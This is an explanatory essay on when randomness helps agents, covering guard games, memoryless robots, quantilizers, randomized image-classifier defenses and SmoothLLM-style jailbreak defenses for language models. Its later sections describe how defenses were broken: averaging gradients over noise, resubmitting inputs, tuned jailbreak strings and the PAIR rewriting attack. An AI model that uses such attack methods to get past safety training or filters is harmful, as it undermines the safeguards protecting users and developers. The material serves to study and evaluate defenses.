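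Suppose a row of 1,000 lamps has exactly 250 lit, all in the left half or all in the right half, and a program must find out which half. Any fixed order of checking can need 251 looks for some arrangements of the lit lamps. A program that checks lamps at random finds a lit one after four looks on average, wherever they are, and its answer is always correct. If the lit lamps are scattered at random within their half, a fixed order that alternates between left and right takes only about 3.5 looks on average. The random order is therefore better only because it protects against arrangements that would make a fixed order slow.

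P versus BPP is the question of whether randomness ever makes a hard problem practical to solve. Aaronson wrote that most researchers expected the answer to be no but seemed far from proving it.

Jaynes's "more thought" can take decades. In November 2026 three researchers published a deterministic method for finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points, in time proportional to the size of the input. Until then only a randomized method had been that fast, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The main ideas came from an AI model. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof that randomness adds nothing for programs with very little memory, a result Fortnow lists in *Open No More* (2026). OpenAI then released a computer-checked version, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). A robot that must act within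 a tenth of a second can't wait for such discoveries, so a good random method may be the best one available to it.

### An opponent who learns habits

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. A thief who gets in through door A takes €9,000, and one who gets in through door B takes €3,000. If the guard always watches A, a thief who has noticed this uses B and takes €3,000 every night. If the guard always watches B, the thief uses A and takes €9,000.

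Now suppose the guard watches A on a random 75% of nights. A thief succeeds 25% of the time at A and 75% of the time at B, and takes €2,250 on average either way. This is a quarter less than the loss under the better fixed rule. The averaging argument doesn't apply, because the thief's choice of door depends on the guard's rule.

Against other thieves, the same mixture loses more than always watching A. A thief who knows nothing about the guard and tosses a coin to pick a door takes an average of €1,500 from a guard who always watches A, but €2,250 from the random guard. A thief who can see the guard before choosing takes €3,000 from a guard who always watches A. From the random guard, he takes €3,000 on 75% of nights and €9,000 on the rest, an average of €4,500. Randomizing therefore helps only if the thief knows the guard's habits but not which door the guard is watching that night.

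A comment on *Can noise have power?* uses a three-bit puzzle to distinguish these kinds of opponent. The puzzle can be restated with a robot that has three cameras pointed at a traffic signal. One camera reports the wrong colour, and the robot has time to read only one of the three. The table shows how often the robot gets the colour right.

| Who picks the faulty camera | Robot always reads camera 1 | Robot reads a random camera |
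|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67% | 67% |
| An attacker who knows the rule but not the draw | 0% | 67% |
| An attacker who also knows the draw | 0% | 0% |

If the robot had time to read all three cameras and take the majority, it would be right every time without randomness. The same distinctions matter for attacks on randomized image classifiers.

An opponent can sometimes predict draws that the designer assumes are secret. Another commenter describes an early rock-paper-scissors programming competition in which one entry worked out the state of the random-number generator and played the move that would beat the next random throw.

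Yudkowsky and Aaronson also disagreed about how often to expect a hostile environment. The method in Yudkowsky's essay combines yes-or-no forecasts from several experts and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. The deterministic version follows the weighted majority, while the random version predicts yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight on yes. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the deterministic version is guaranteed to make at most about 34 mistakes, and the random version at most about 19 on average.

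Yudkowsky objected that both figures apply to an adversarial environment, and predicted that the deterministic version would usually do better in practice. For example, if yes has 70% of the weight and is right 70% of the time, the deterministic version is right 70% of the time and the random version only 58%. A commenter simulated independent experts and also found that the random version did worse on average.

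Against a real opponent, the random version can actually make fewer mistakes, not just have a better proven bound. Suppose one expert always says yes and the other always says no. An opponent who can predict the deterministic forecast can make it wrong in all 100 rounds, although the better expert is wrong in at most 50. The random version is guaranteed to make no more than 71 mistakes on average. A designer therefore has to judge whether anyone is likely to study the agent's behavior.

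### An agent that can't remember

An agent without memory may need randomness even when it has no opponent. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms that look identical to its camera. The exit is on the left in one room and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn leaves the robot where it was. If it always turns left, it leaves the first room at once but stays in the second forever. If it picks a side at random each time, it gets out of either room in two tries on average, and the chance that it is still inside after ten tries is about 0.1%.

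Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, analysed a version where the agent keeps moving between two such states. The correct action earns a reward and takes the agent to the other state, where the opposite action is correct. The wrong action loses the same amount and leaves the agent in place. With rewards of 1 point, a fixed rule at best earns one point and then loses one at every later step. Choosing at random earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last move can alternate, earning a point at every step after a correct start. If each later step counts for 10% less than the one before, the totals are −8, 0 and 10 respectively. Scaling up the rewards and penalties can make the gaps between these totals as large as desired.

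The averaging argument still holds for complete plans. Any series of random turns, such as "left, left, right", is a fixed plan, and at least one fixed plan is as good as the average or better. But a robot without memory can't follow such a plan, because it can't keep track of how many turns it has made. With a single bit of memory, it can alternate between left and right and leave either room within two tries, which is better than turning at random.

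For random turning to help, the robot must also survive its mistakes. If a wrong turn led to a staircase instead of a wall, the robot would fall on its first turn half the time under either rule.

### Limits on average cost

Designers often ask an agent to earn as much as possible while keeping its average damage within a limit. Suppose a fast route earns 10 points per trip and does €2 of damage, while a slow route earns 4 points and does none. If the limit is an average of €1 per trip, the slow route is the only fixed choice that meets it. An agent that picks its route by a fair coin toss before each trip also meets the limit, and earns 7 points on average.

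The mixture does better because the limit applies to average damage, so the robot can take the fast route some of the time but not every time. With one limit and finitely many fixed policies, the best mixture never needs more than two of them. But half of this robot's trips still do €2 of damage, twice the limit. If a single trip could ruin a customer's floor, keeping the average within the limit would not prevent that.

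Agents trained to keep an average cost within a limit can have the same problem on a larger scale. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared three training methods on simulated tasks with a cost limit of 15 per episode. PPO-Lag, which controlled only the average cost, had a 90th-percentile cost well above 15. The other two methods controlled the 90th percentile directly and kept it within the limit. Episodes also varied for reasons other than the agent's random choices, so the comparison doesn't show how much those choices contributed.

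Choosing at random can still help when the limit is on the share of bad trips. If at most 10% of trips may do more than €1 of damage, the best mixture takes the fast route on 10% of trips and earns 4.6 points on average. Choosing at random stops helping only when the limit applies to every trip.

A robot that makes repeated trips can get the same average without flipping a coin by alternating between the routes. After 100 trips it has done exactly €100 of damage, whereas with the coin the total has a standard deviation of €10. The designer could also replace the limit with a penalty, for example by subtracting 4 points for each euro of damage. The fast route would then be worth 2 points and the slow one 4, so a fixed choice would again be best.

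### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

An agent may also have a flawed goal. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that might crash the stock market because it was told to make money there and nobody told it not to cause a crash. *New paper* summarizes *Quantilizers* (2016) by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions a trusted source might take, instead of searching for the highest-scoring action.

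A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as the probability that a careful person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability under γ, and samples from the actions it kept in proportion to γ. As *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines it, actions that tie at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to γ.

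Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out, and assume it is never negative. The quantilizer takes each action with a probability Q(a) of at most γ(a)/q, because it discards some actions and scales up the rest by a factor of 1/q. Therefore

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ γ(a)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c]

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted source's, even if nobody has specified which actions are harmful. If the trusted source is a careful person who does €2 of unintended damage per task on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most €20 on average, and one with q = 0.01 does at most €200.

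To see what the agent gains in return, suppose a careful person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, which score from 1 to 1,000. The top-scoring plan exploits a flaw in the score and does €1 million of damage, while the others do none.

| Rule | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the person (q = 1) | 500.5 | 0.1% | €1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 1% | €10,000 |
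| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 10% | €100,000 |
| Take the top-scoring plan | 1,000 | 100% | €1,000,000 |

In this example, q = 0.1 gives most of the possible gain in score with a hundredth of the worst expected harm. If the designer knew which plan was harmful, always choosing the second-best plan would be better still. The randomness protects a designer who doesn't know, because it never makes any action much more likely than it was for the trusted source. Carey (2019) explains in *When to use quantilization* that an agent that maximizes a blend of score and similarity to human behaviour lacks this protection, because it also tends to settle on one fixed action. Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score among all rules with the same limit on how much more likely an action can become.

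Some fixed choices have a useful guarantee too. If a careful person would stop the robot 20% of the time in a given situation, an agent that always stops there does at most five times the person's expected harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 has the same bound. Randomness is necessary when there are many possible actions and the trusted source takes each good one only rarely.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the base is a person's actions, and these have a one in a million chance of causing a death, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may have a chance as high as one in 10,000. A uniform distribution over all possible actions offers little protection, because it makes each bizarre plan as likely as each sensible one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers with a uniform base in its study of decision rules that tend to seek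 power.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad results, and when decisions repeat. Suppose a disaster requires six unusual steps in a row, and a careful person takes each with probability 10%. The person causes the disaster once in a million attempts. If those steps score highest, an agent that quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1 causes it every time. Quantilizing over whole plans instead restores the limit of ten times the person's risk, but requires a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

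A safe quantilizer may also not be very capable. A simple way to build one is to sample N plans from a model of human behaviour and use the highest-scoring one. Each plan is then at most N times as likely to be used as it was under the model, so the expected harm grows by at most a factor of N. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that with a single sample, the agent is no more capable than a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, and sampling more plans makes both more likely.

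Carey concludes that quantilizing is best only under particular assumptions about harm. If the possible harm has a fixed ceiling, taking the highest-scoring action may be better. If even a slight departure from human behaviour could do unlimited harm, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Carey leaves it to future experiments to show whether important real tasks fall between these two cases. Even if they do, the guarantee for quantilizing covers only expected harm, so a single unlucky draw can still pick a disastrous plan.

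### Breaking ties between identical robots

*Why Be Random?*, a philosophy paper, notes that in decision theory an agent choosing between two equally good options may break the tie in any way, random or not. Identical agents have a harder problem because they must break the tie differently from one another.

Suppose two identical robots reach opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for one. They run the same deterministic program, and each sees the mirror image of what the other sees, so they either both wait or both advance and collide. They can stay stuck forever. If each independently advances with probability one half in every round, there is a one-half chance per round that exactly one advances, so they take two rounds on average to break the tie. The averaging argument fails here because one robot can't change its program without changing the other's.

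The right amount of randomness depends on how harmful a collision would be. If each robot advances with a probability of 50% in each round, the chance that they collide before one gets through is about 33%. If each advances with a probability of 10%, that chance falls to about 5%, but the tie lasts 5.6 rounds on average. The right amount also depends on the number of robots. With ten robots at one doorway, the chance that exactly one advances in a given round is about 1% if each advances with a probability of 50%, and 39% if each advances with a probability of 10%.

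Giving the robots different serial numbers and letting the robot with the lowest number go first avoids both the collisions and the wait. Randomness is useful when the robots have no such numbers or can't communicate them, for example because they come from different manufacturers.

### Noisy bots that helped people coordinate

Groups can also get stuck when no two members are in the same position. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) tested whether a few slightly random bots could help. The study recruited 4,000 people for 230 online games. In each game, 20 players in a network chose one of three colours and tried to differ from all their neighbours. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, and the group had five minutes to remove every conflict.

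Such a group can reach a dead end in which conflicts remain but no player can reduce their own. Someone then has to accept more conflicts for a while so that others can change their colours. In most games, the researchers replaced three of the players with bots. A bot normally chose the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with its neighbours, but with a set probability of 0%, 10% or 30% it chose a colour at random. The researchers also varied the bots' positions in the network.

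Placing bots with 10% noise in well-connected positions reduced the median time to a solution by 55.6%, from about 232 seconds to 103, compared with groups made up only of people. Bots with no noise or 30% noise did not clearly improve solution time. The 10% bots also helped beyond their immediate neighbours, because they changed how people played with one another.

A rough calculation suggests why 30% was too much. Each bot made a decision every 1.5 seconds, so the three together made two per second. A random draw from three colours misses the best one two-thirds of the time. At 30% noise, the bots therefore made a disruptive choice about every 2.5 seconds, which gave people little time to settle. At 10% noise, they made one about every 7.5 seconds.

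The bots without noise were a weak baseline because they never made a move that left them temporarily worse off. A deterministic bot that changed colour whenever a conflict had lasted ten seconds might also have freed a stuck group. A coordinator who could see the whole network could simply have assigned the colours, so the argument for noise depends on each player seeing only a few neighbours. A wrong colour in this game wasted only a little time. Random moves by robots in a crowded warehouse might also clear a jam, but some would cause collisions.

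## Why did many randomized defenses prove weaker than reported?

The guard at the two doors gains from randomizing because the thief doesn't know which door the guard is watching. Designers of image classifiers hoped to gain the same advantage by altering every picture at random before classifying it, so that an attacker would have to prepare the picture without knowing which alteration would follow. Several such defenses did well in their designers' own tests and then failed completely when other researchers attacked them.

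*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference. Three made random choices while classifying. One enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger blank background. Another removed random pixels and filled the gaps, or rebuilt the picture from patches of clean pictures. The third switched off random neurons. The resizing defense had kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' strongest attack, and the best version of the second defense had kept more than 60%. The paper's new attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%.

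A standard attack uses the network's gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel value affects the classifier's score. The attacker repeatedly shifts every value slightly in the harmful direction, keeping the total change within a size limit. A random defense changes the gradient with every draw. The designers of the resizing defense had attacked a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and the resulting pictures fooled the classifier only on that set. They called an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible".

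There are about 12,500 combinations, but an attacker doesn't need to go through them all. Athalye and colleagues drew fresh alterations t at each step and followed the average gradient, a method called expectation over transformation. It relies on the identity

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

Averaging the gradients over random draws gives the gradient of the average response, so the attacker can lower the classifier's average score without predicting any single draw. Ten draws per step were enough against the defense that switched off neurons. The attack also succeeded on every picture against the resizing defense, even when success meant fooling the classifier ten times out of ten.

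### Noise that hides a weakness from a test

Suppose the true slope for one pixel value is 1, and the defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each measurement. A single draw points in the harmful direction only 58% of the time, so an attack that takes a few large steps based on single draws fails. A tester who stops there will report that the classifier is robust, even though an image that fools it exists. Averaging 100 draws would give the harmful direction 98% of the time.

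The averaging can also happen across steps. If the attacker takes 100 small steps and uses one draw for each, about 58 go the right way and 42 the wrong way, a net gain of 16. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that this was usually enough. The researchers took five defenses that earlier attackers had broken by averaging draws within each step, used one draw per step instead, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Against the resizing defense, 200 gradient computations worked as well as 30,000 had before.

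Averaging gradients over several random draws at each attack step clearly helped only when the noise was strong. Against randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack with ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an attack with one draw per step and the same total of 1,000 gradient computations. Most of the earlier defenses were apparently not random enough to stop an ordinary attack run for many steps.

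Later designers added more randomness. One defense combined 25 kinds of random transformation, and nobody broke it for three years. That delay is weak evidence of robustness, because complicated noise also makes a defense slow and difficult to test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from a series of broken defenses that randomness seldom helps unless it serves a specific purpose in the design.

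Testers can also make the opposite mistake and underrate a defense. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must target the defense's average answer, and that attackers who estimate it from too few draws may report false successes. Suppose a defense labels a picture correctly on 60% of draws. A majority vote over 11 draws is wrong 25% of the time, so an attacker who checks such a vote after each of 20 steps will almost certainly see a failure, even though a vote over thousands of draws would still give the right label.

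### Protection that comes from mistakes

Strong noise makes a classifier inaccurate, so designers usually train it on noisy pictures until it classifies them well. Gao and colleagues show that this training removes the protection. In their example, each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses the input's sign to choose the class, and the defense adds noise with a mean of 1. The table applies their formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5.

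| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained for the noise | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. By that measure the noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as retraining and voting restore accuracy. The last column counts every input, and there the noise never helps. Part of the apparent gain doesn't come from randomness, since adding a constant 1 to every input would raise the third column to 84.1%.

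Gao and colleagues found the same effect on real pictures when they tested up to six of the 25 random transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training the network on transformed pictures raised its accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. A network trained this way learns to respond almost as if the transformations weren't there, so an attacker can mostly ignore them.

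### Repeated tries with the same picture

A random defense also gives the attacker a new chance each time they resubmit the same picture. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a classifier draws fresh noise each time and labels a picture correctly on 99% of tries, it has only a 37% chance of being right on all 100 tries. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the network or improve the picture.

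A derandomized version is either always right or always wrong about a given picture, so repeated tries don't change the result. If its fixed draws came from the same distribution, it has the same 99% chance of being right on the first try.

Taking a vote over many noisy copies reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When Lucas and colleagues repeatedly submitted CIFAR-10 pictures to a smoothed classifier, its accuracy fell below that of the derandomized version, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. These failures come from near ties. If each copy has a 70% chance of getting the right label, a vote over 101 copies almost never fails. If the chance is only 55%, the vote fails 16% of the time, and ten tries produce at least one failure 82% of the time.

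The drawback of fixed draws is that a picture that fools the classifier once will fool it every time. Fixed draws also give no advantage against an attacker who submits 100 different pictures, if the errors on those pictures are independent. A robot's camera rarely records exactly the same picture twice, so sensor noise may give an attacker some new chances even with fixed draws.

### The same defenses with the noise fixed

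Fixing the noise in advance ought to help an attacker who can see inside the network, because the attacker then knows exactly which noise the classifier will add. Lucas and colleagues tested this by running standard gradient attacks on random and derandomized versions of three defenses. With smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote used around five noisy copies. The second defense adds noise and then uses a network to make the image more typical, and its two versions were nearly identical in robustness. In both cases the protection seems to come from averaging or cleaning, and keeping the noise unpredictable adds almost nothing.

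The third defense adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns, and 88% with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising step, which is deterministic.

The remaining 21 points may reflect a real benefit of varying the noise, since a picture that fools the classifier under one noise pattern may fail under another. Or the changing noise may only have disrupted the attack, as it did in the 2018 tests. Lucas and colleagues name a standard attack for this test and don't mention averaging over the noise. Disruption is a plausible explanation because alternating between two patterns recovered 16 of the 21 points, even though the alternation is fairly predictable. But fooling the classifier under two patterns is also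 harder than fooling it under one. A better test would average the gradients over all the patterns, then run the same attack on a fixed vote over those patterns.

Theory also supports fixing the draws, but it requires far more than five. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a classifier with enough draws, fixed once, is very likely to be about as robust as the random original. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, but it can still be large. If an attacker can move each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are 17^3072 possible attacks. A standard bound then requires about 435,000 draws to keep the success rate of every attack within 10 percentage points of its true average.

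If an attacker knows the fixed random draws, the smoothing certificate no longer holds, because the attacker can look for a picture whose copies under those draws mislead the vote. Levine and Feizi's exact method keeps its certificate because it counts every possible shift.

Fixing the random draws also allows a more thorough search for weaknesses. Lucas and colleagues test every point on a grid in a one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around a picture. With a random defense, each point would need many tries. They tried the grid search on a deterministic defense already known to hide its gradients. It found 95% of the pictures that any method had shown to be vulnerable, while a gradient attack with one start found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. A large gap suggests that the defense makes harmful changes harder to find without making them rarer.

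### Attackers who can only submit pictures

An attacker who can't compute gradients has to learn from the classifier's outputs, and noise increases the number of queries this takes. Suppose one altered picture fools the classifier on 30% of tries and another on 20%. The attacker needs about 100 tries with each to identify the better one 95% of the time. If the service blocks users after 50 suspicious requests, the noise could stop the attack.

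Gao and colleagues accept this exception in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a plain-language account of their work, but they found no evidence that random transformations work against attackers who can see inside the network. In their paper, they add that an outside attacker may be able to work out the transformations and average over them on another computer, unless the defender keeps changing them. The protection also depends heavily on the limit on requests, since without it the attacker could keep trying.

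Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested an attacker with plenty of time. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to alter traffic-sign pictures one pixel at a time, up to 32 pixels. In one setting, the program saw only the classifier's label. In others, it also saw some or all of the classifier's confidence scores. In the noisy setting, the scores for all the wrong classes were random, so the noise changed what the attacker saw but not the classification.

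The noise slowed the attacker at first, but by the end of training its average success r、ate for each classifier differed by 1 to 2 points between settings, at about 73%, 74% and 83% for the three classifiers. The attacker did best with noisy scores in four of the 43 sign classes for one classifier, two for another and one for the third. In the most extreme case, its success rate was up to 30 points higher than with labels alone and 16 to 17 points higher than in the other settings.

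Bakos and colleagues suggest that the noise can help train the attacker. That is possible, but seven cases out of 129 combinations of class and classifier could also reflect differences between training runs. On one classifier, the attacker did best in ten classes when it saw only the label, which is hard to explain by how much information it had. The convergence of the averages is stronger evidence, and suggests that noisy scores delay a persistent attacker without stopping it.

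### When a random classifier beats every fixed one

Randomness can help in principle, even though these defenses failed. Suppose two classifiers read pedestrian signals. A sticker at the top of a signal fools the first and a sticker at the bottom fools the second, but an attacker can place only one. The attacker can always fool either classifier used alone, but can fool a program that picks between them by coin toss only half the time.

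Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for such mixtures:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average gap

Risk is the error rate under the best attack. The gap for a picture is the share of members that an attacker could fool using a separate change for each, minus the largest share that a single change can fool at once. With the stickers, the members' average risk is 1 and the gap is 1 − ½ = ½, so the mixture's risk is 1 − ½ = ½. The mixture has a lower risk than its best member only if the average gap exceeds the members' average risk minus the best member's risk. In one example, the best straight-line classifier has a risk of 1/3, and a mixture of two straight-line classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

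However, a fixed combination of the members may do just as well. Suppose the stickers work on red and green signals alike, and the program answers "red" if either classifier sees red. Any single sticker then makes the program misread green signals but not red ones. If 60% of signals are red, this rule fails on 40% of all signals, compared with 50% for the coin toss. For a robot at a kerb the rule is better still, because mistaking green for red only makes it wait.

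Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any random classifier with two classes, some fixed rule is at least as robust. Each rule gives one of the answers when that answer's share of the random classifier's votes reaches a threshold, which varies from rule to rule. The random classifier's risk is at least the average of the rules' risks, and the best rule can't be worse than that average. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, the fixed rule is a form of randomized smoothing with an adjustable vote threshold.

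With three classes, the proof no longer works. Suppose a robot sorts parcels by three equally common labels, A, B and C, and an attacker can smudge any label into a blend with either of the others. A blend of A and B could have started as either. If the robot follows a fixed rule, it always gives the same answer for a given blend, so at most one label can be read correctly in both of its blends. The attacker can therefore make the robot misread at least two-thirds of parcels. A robot that chooses at random between the two possible labels misreads only half.

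This advantage holds only when the attacker gets a single try. If the attacker can send the same parcel past the robot twice, the random robot misreads it at least once 75% of the time, while the best fixed rule still fails on 67% of parcels. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that they measure average accuracy, whereas Lucas and colleagues count any failure in a series of tries. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct several further cases with more than two classes in which randomizing greatly reduces the lowest achievable risk. They also identify three conditions that the data must meet for randomizing to help.

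Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved a seemingly more general result earlier, in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*: a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier, even with two classes. But their attacker is penalized for changing pictures, and so leaves some of them alone, while the attacker in the two-class proof faces no penalty.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture for CIFAR-10. They trained one classifier on attacked pictures, trained a second on pictures that fooled the first, and used the first classifier 80% of the time. Under attack, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked pictures. On clean pictures, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single classifier.

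The attack in this test may have been too weak. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves that standard attacks on mixtures can miss harmful changes, even when the members are linear classifiers. For example, if brightening a picture fools one member and darkening it fools the other, the two gradients can cancel out. An attack that follows their average then leaves the picture unchanged, although a step in either direction would fool one of the members. Averaging gradients broke the defenses of 2018, but against a mixture like this one, the attacker does better to target a single member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) cite the 2022 paper as showing that existing training methods for mixtures, including Pinot's, are inadequate.

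A mixture is useful only if no single change to the input can fool all its members. Gao and colleagues suggest dividing a task into independent parts, for example by recognizing a spoken command from separate frequency bands. If the program does well on each band alone and picks one at random, an attack on one band fails whenever the program uses another. With three bands and an attacker who can disturb only one, the random choice fails a third of the time. A majority vote over all three would never fail, so the random choice makes sense mainly when the program has time to process only one band.

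## Does noise make language models safer?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get around this training by rewording a request or adding text to it, which is called a jailbreak. Noise can affect a refusal in three places. A defense can randomly alter the prompt before it reaches the model, and the software that generates the answer can pick each word at random. Someone with access to the network can also add random values to its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

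### A vote over altered prompts

Some jailbreaks end in a string of odd characters that a search program has tuned until the model complies. By default, one such program sends the model about 256,000 queries to produce a single string. The result is brittle, and changing a tenth of its characters usually breaks it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defense on this weakness:

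1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a share of the characters in each copy at random, for example 10%.
2. Let the model answer every copy, and let a judge program label each answer as jailbroken or not.
3. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the others.

Without the defense, the tuned strings succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two open models. With more than six copies, they succeeded on less than 1% of requests to either model. Even two copies reduced the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, because both answers must be jailbroken to form a majority.

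The defense multiplies the computation needed by the number of copies, and the altered characters also make ordinary questions harder to answer. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters altered, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Suppose each of ten altered copies has the same probability of leading to an unsafe answer, independently of the others. The vote returns an unsafe answer if six or more of the ten are unsafe. Without the vote, an attacker who collects all ten answers needs only one unsafe answer.

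| Chance that one answer is unsafe | At least one of ten is unsafe | Six or more of ten are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 97% |

Voting makes the more common outcome even more common. If 30% of single answers are unsafe, voting cuts the risk to 5%. If 60% are unsafe, voting does slightly worse than a single answer. An attacker can also resubmit the same prompt, just as they can resubmit the same image to a randomized classifier. At a 5% risk per vote, ten submissions produce at least one unsafe answer 40% of the time.

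The table applies to one prompt at a time, so applying it to an average over many prompts can be misleading. Suppose half of an attacker's prompts never work on altered copies and the other half work on 60% of them. The average is 30%, but the vote fails on 32% of prompts, not the 5% expected if every prompt worked on 30% of copies, so it gives no protection overall.

### Is the noise in the prompt necessary?

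A filter without any randomness also stops the tuned strings. It blocks prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. Robey and colleagues found that such a filter reduced the success of these attacks to near zero, as their own defense did.

The noisy defense did better than the perplexity filter against a different attack called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary sentences until the target complies. Across four models, the noisy defense cut PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for the filter. With the noisy defense, the success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

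If the judge can recognize harmful content, the system could also do without noise by answering the original prompt once and withholding the answer if the judge flags it. But some judges only check for stock refusal phrases and classify every other answer as a jailbreak. Used as a filter, such a judge would block nearly all helpful answers. It can still be used in the vote, because most copies of a harmless prompt get a helpful answer and the defense returns one of them.

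A crude judge can also distort the measurements. When the researchers altered too many characters, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and several common judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak. Part of the apparent harm at high noise levels therefore came from these replies.

Adaptive attacks are a stricter test, but they are hard to build because random character changes block the gradients that the attack's search follows. Robey and colleagues attacked a smoother stand-in for their defense, then tried the resulting strings on the real one, where they did no better than ordinary attack strings. That is encouraging, but the randomized image defenses also withstood their designers' attacks until someone found a better way to average over the noise. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tests a newer smoothing defense with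 an adapted version of PAIR, because only attacks that need no gradients can target it directly.

### What the certificates assume

SmoothLLM comes with a certificate, which assumes that an attack string always fails once k or more of its characters change. Let a be the chance that one altered copy gets a safe answer. Under the assumption, a is roughly the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the attack string. The defense then returns a safe answer with probability

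Σ C(N, t)·aᵗ·(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. Attacks succeed less often as more characters change, but the success rate never drops to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the rate followed the curve 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed, so it levels off at about 1.3%. The paper's own certificate allows an attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes.

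In the paper's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which are the attack string, and the defense changes 24. The example sets k to 6 and ε to 5%. At least six changes fall within the attack string on about 98% of copies, so each copy gets a safe answer at least 93% of the time. The paper suggests using ten copies to reach a 95% success rate for the defense. By the formula, two copies would give 99.5%, and ten would give 99.998%.

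The second figure is too optimistic to rely on. The formula requires ε to hold for each attack string separately, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many strings. If 5% of the strings survived every alteration and the rest never did, the average would also be 5%. Those strings would get past the defense however many copies it used, so it would succeed only 95% of the time. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense.

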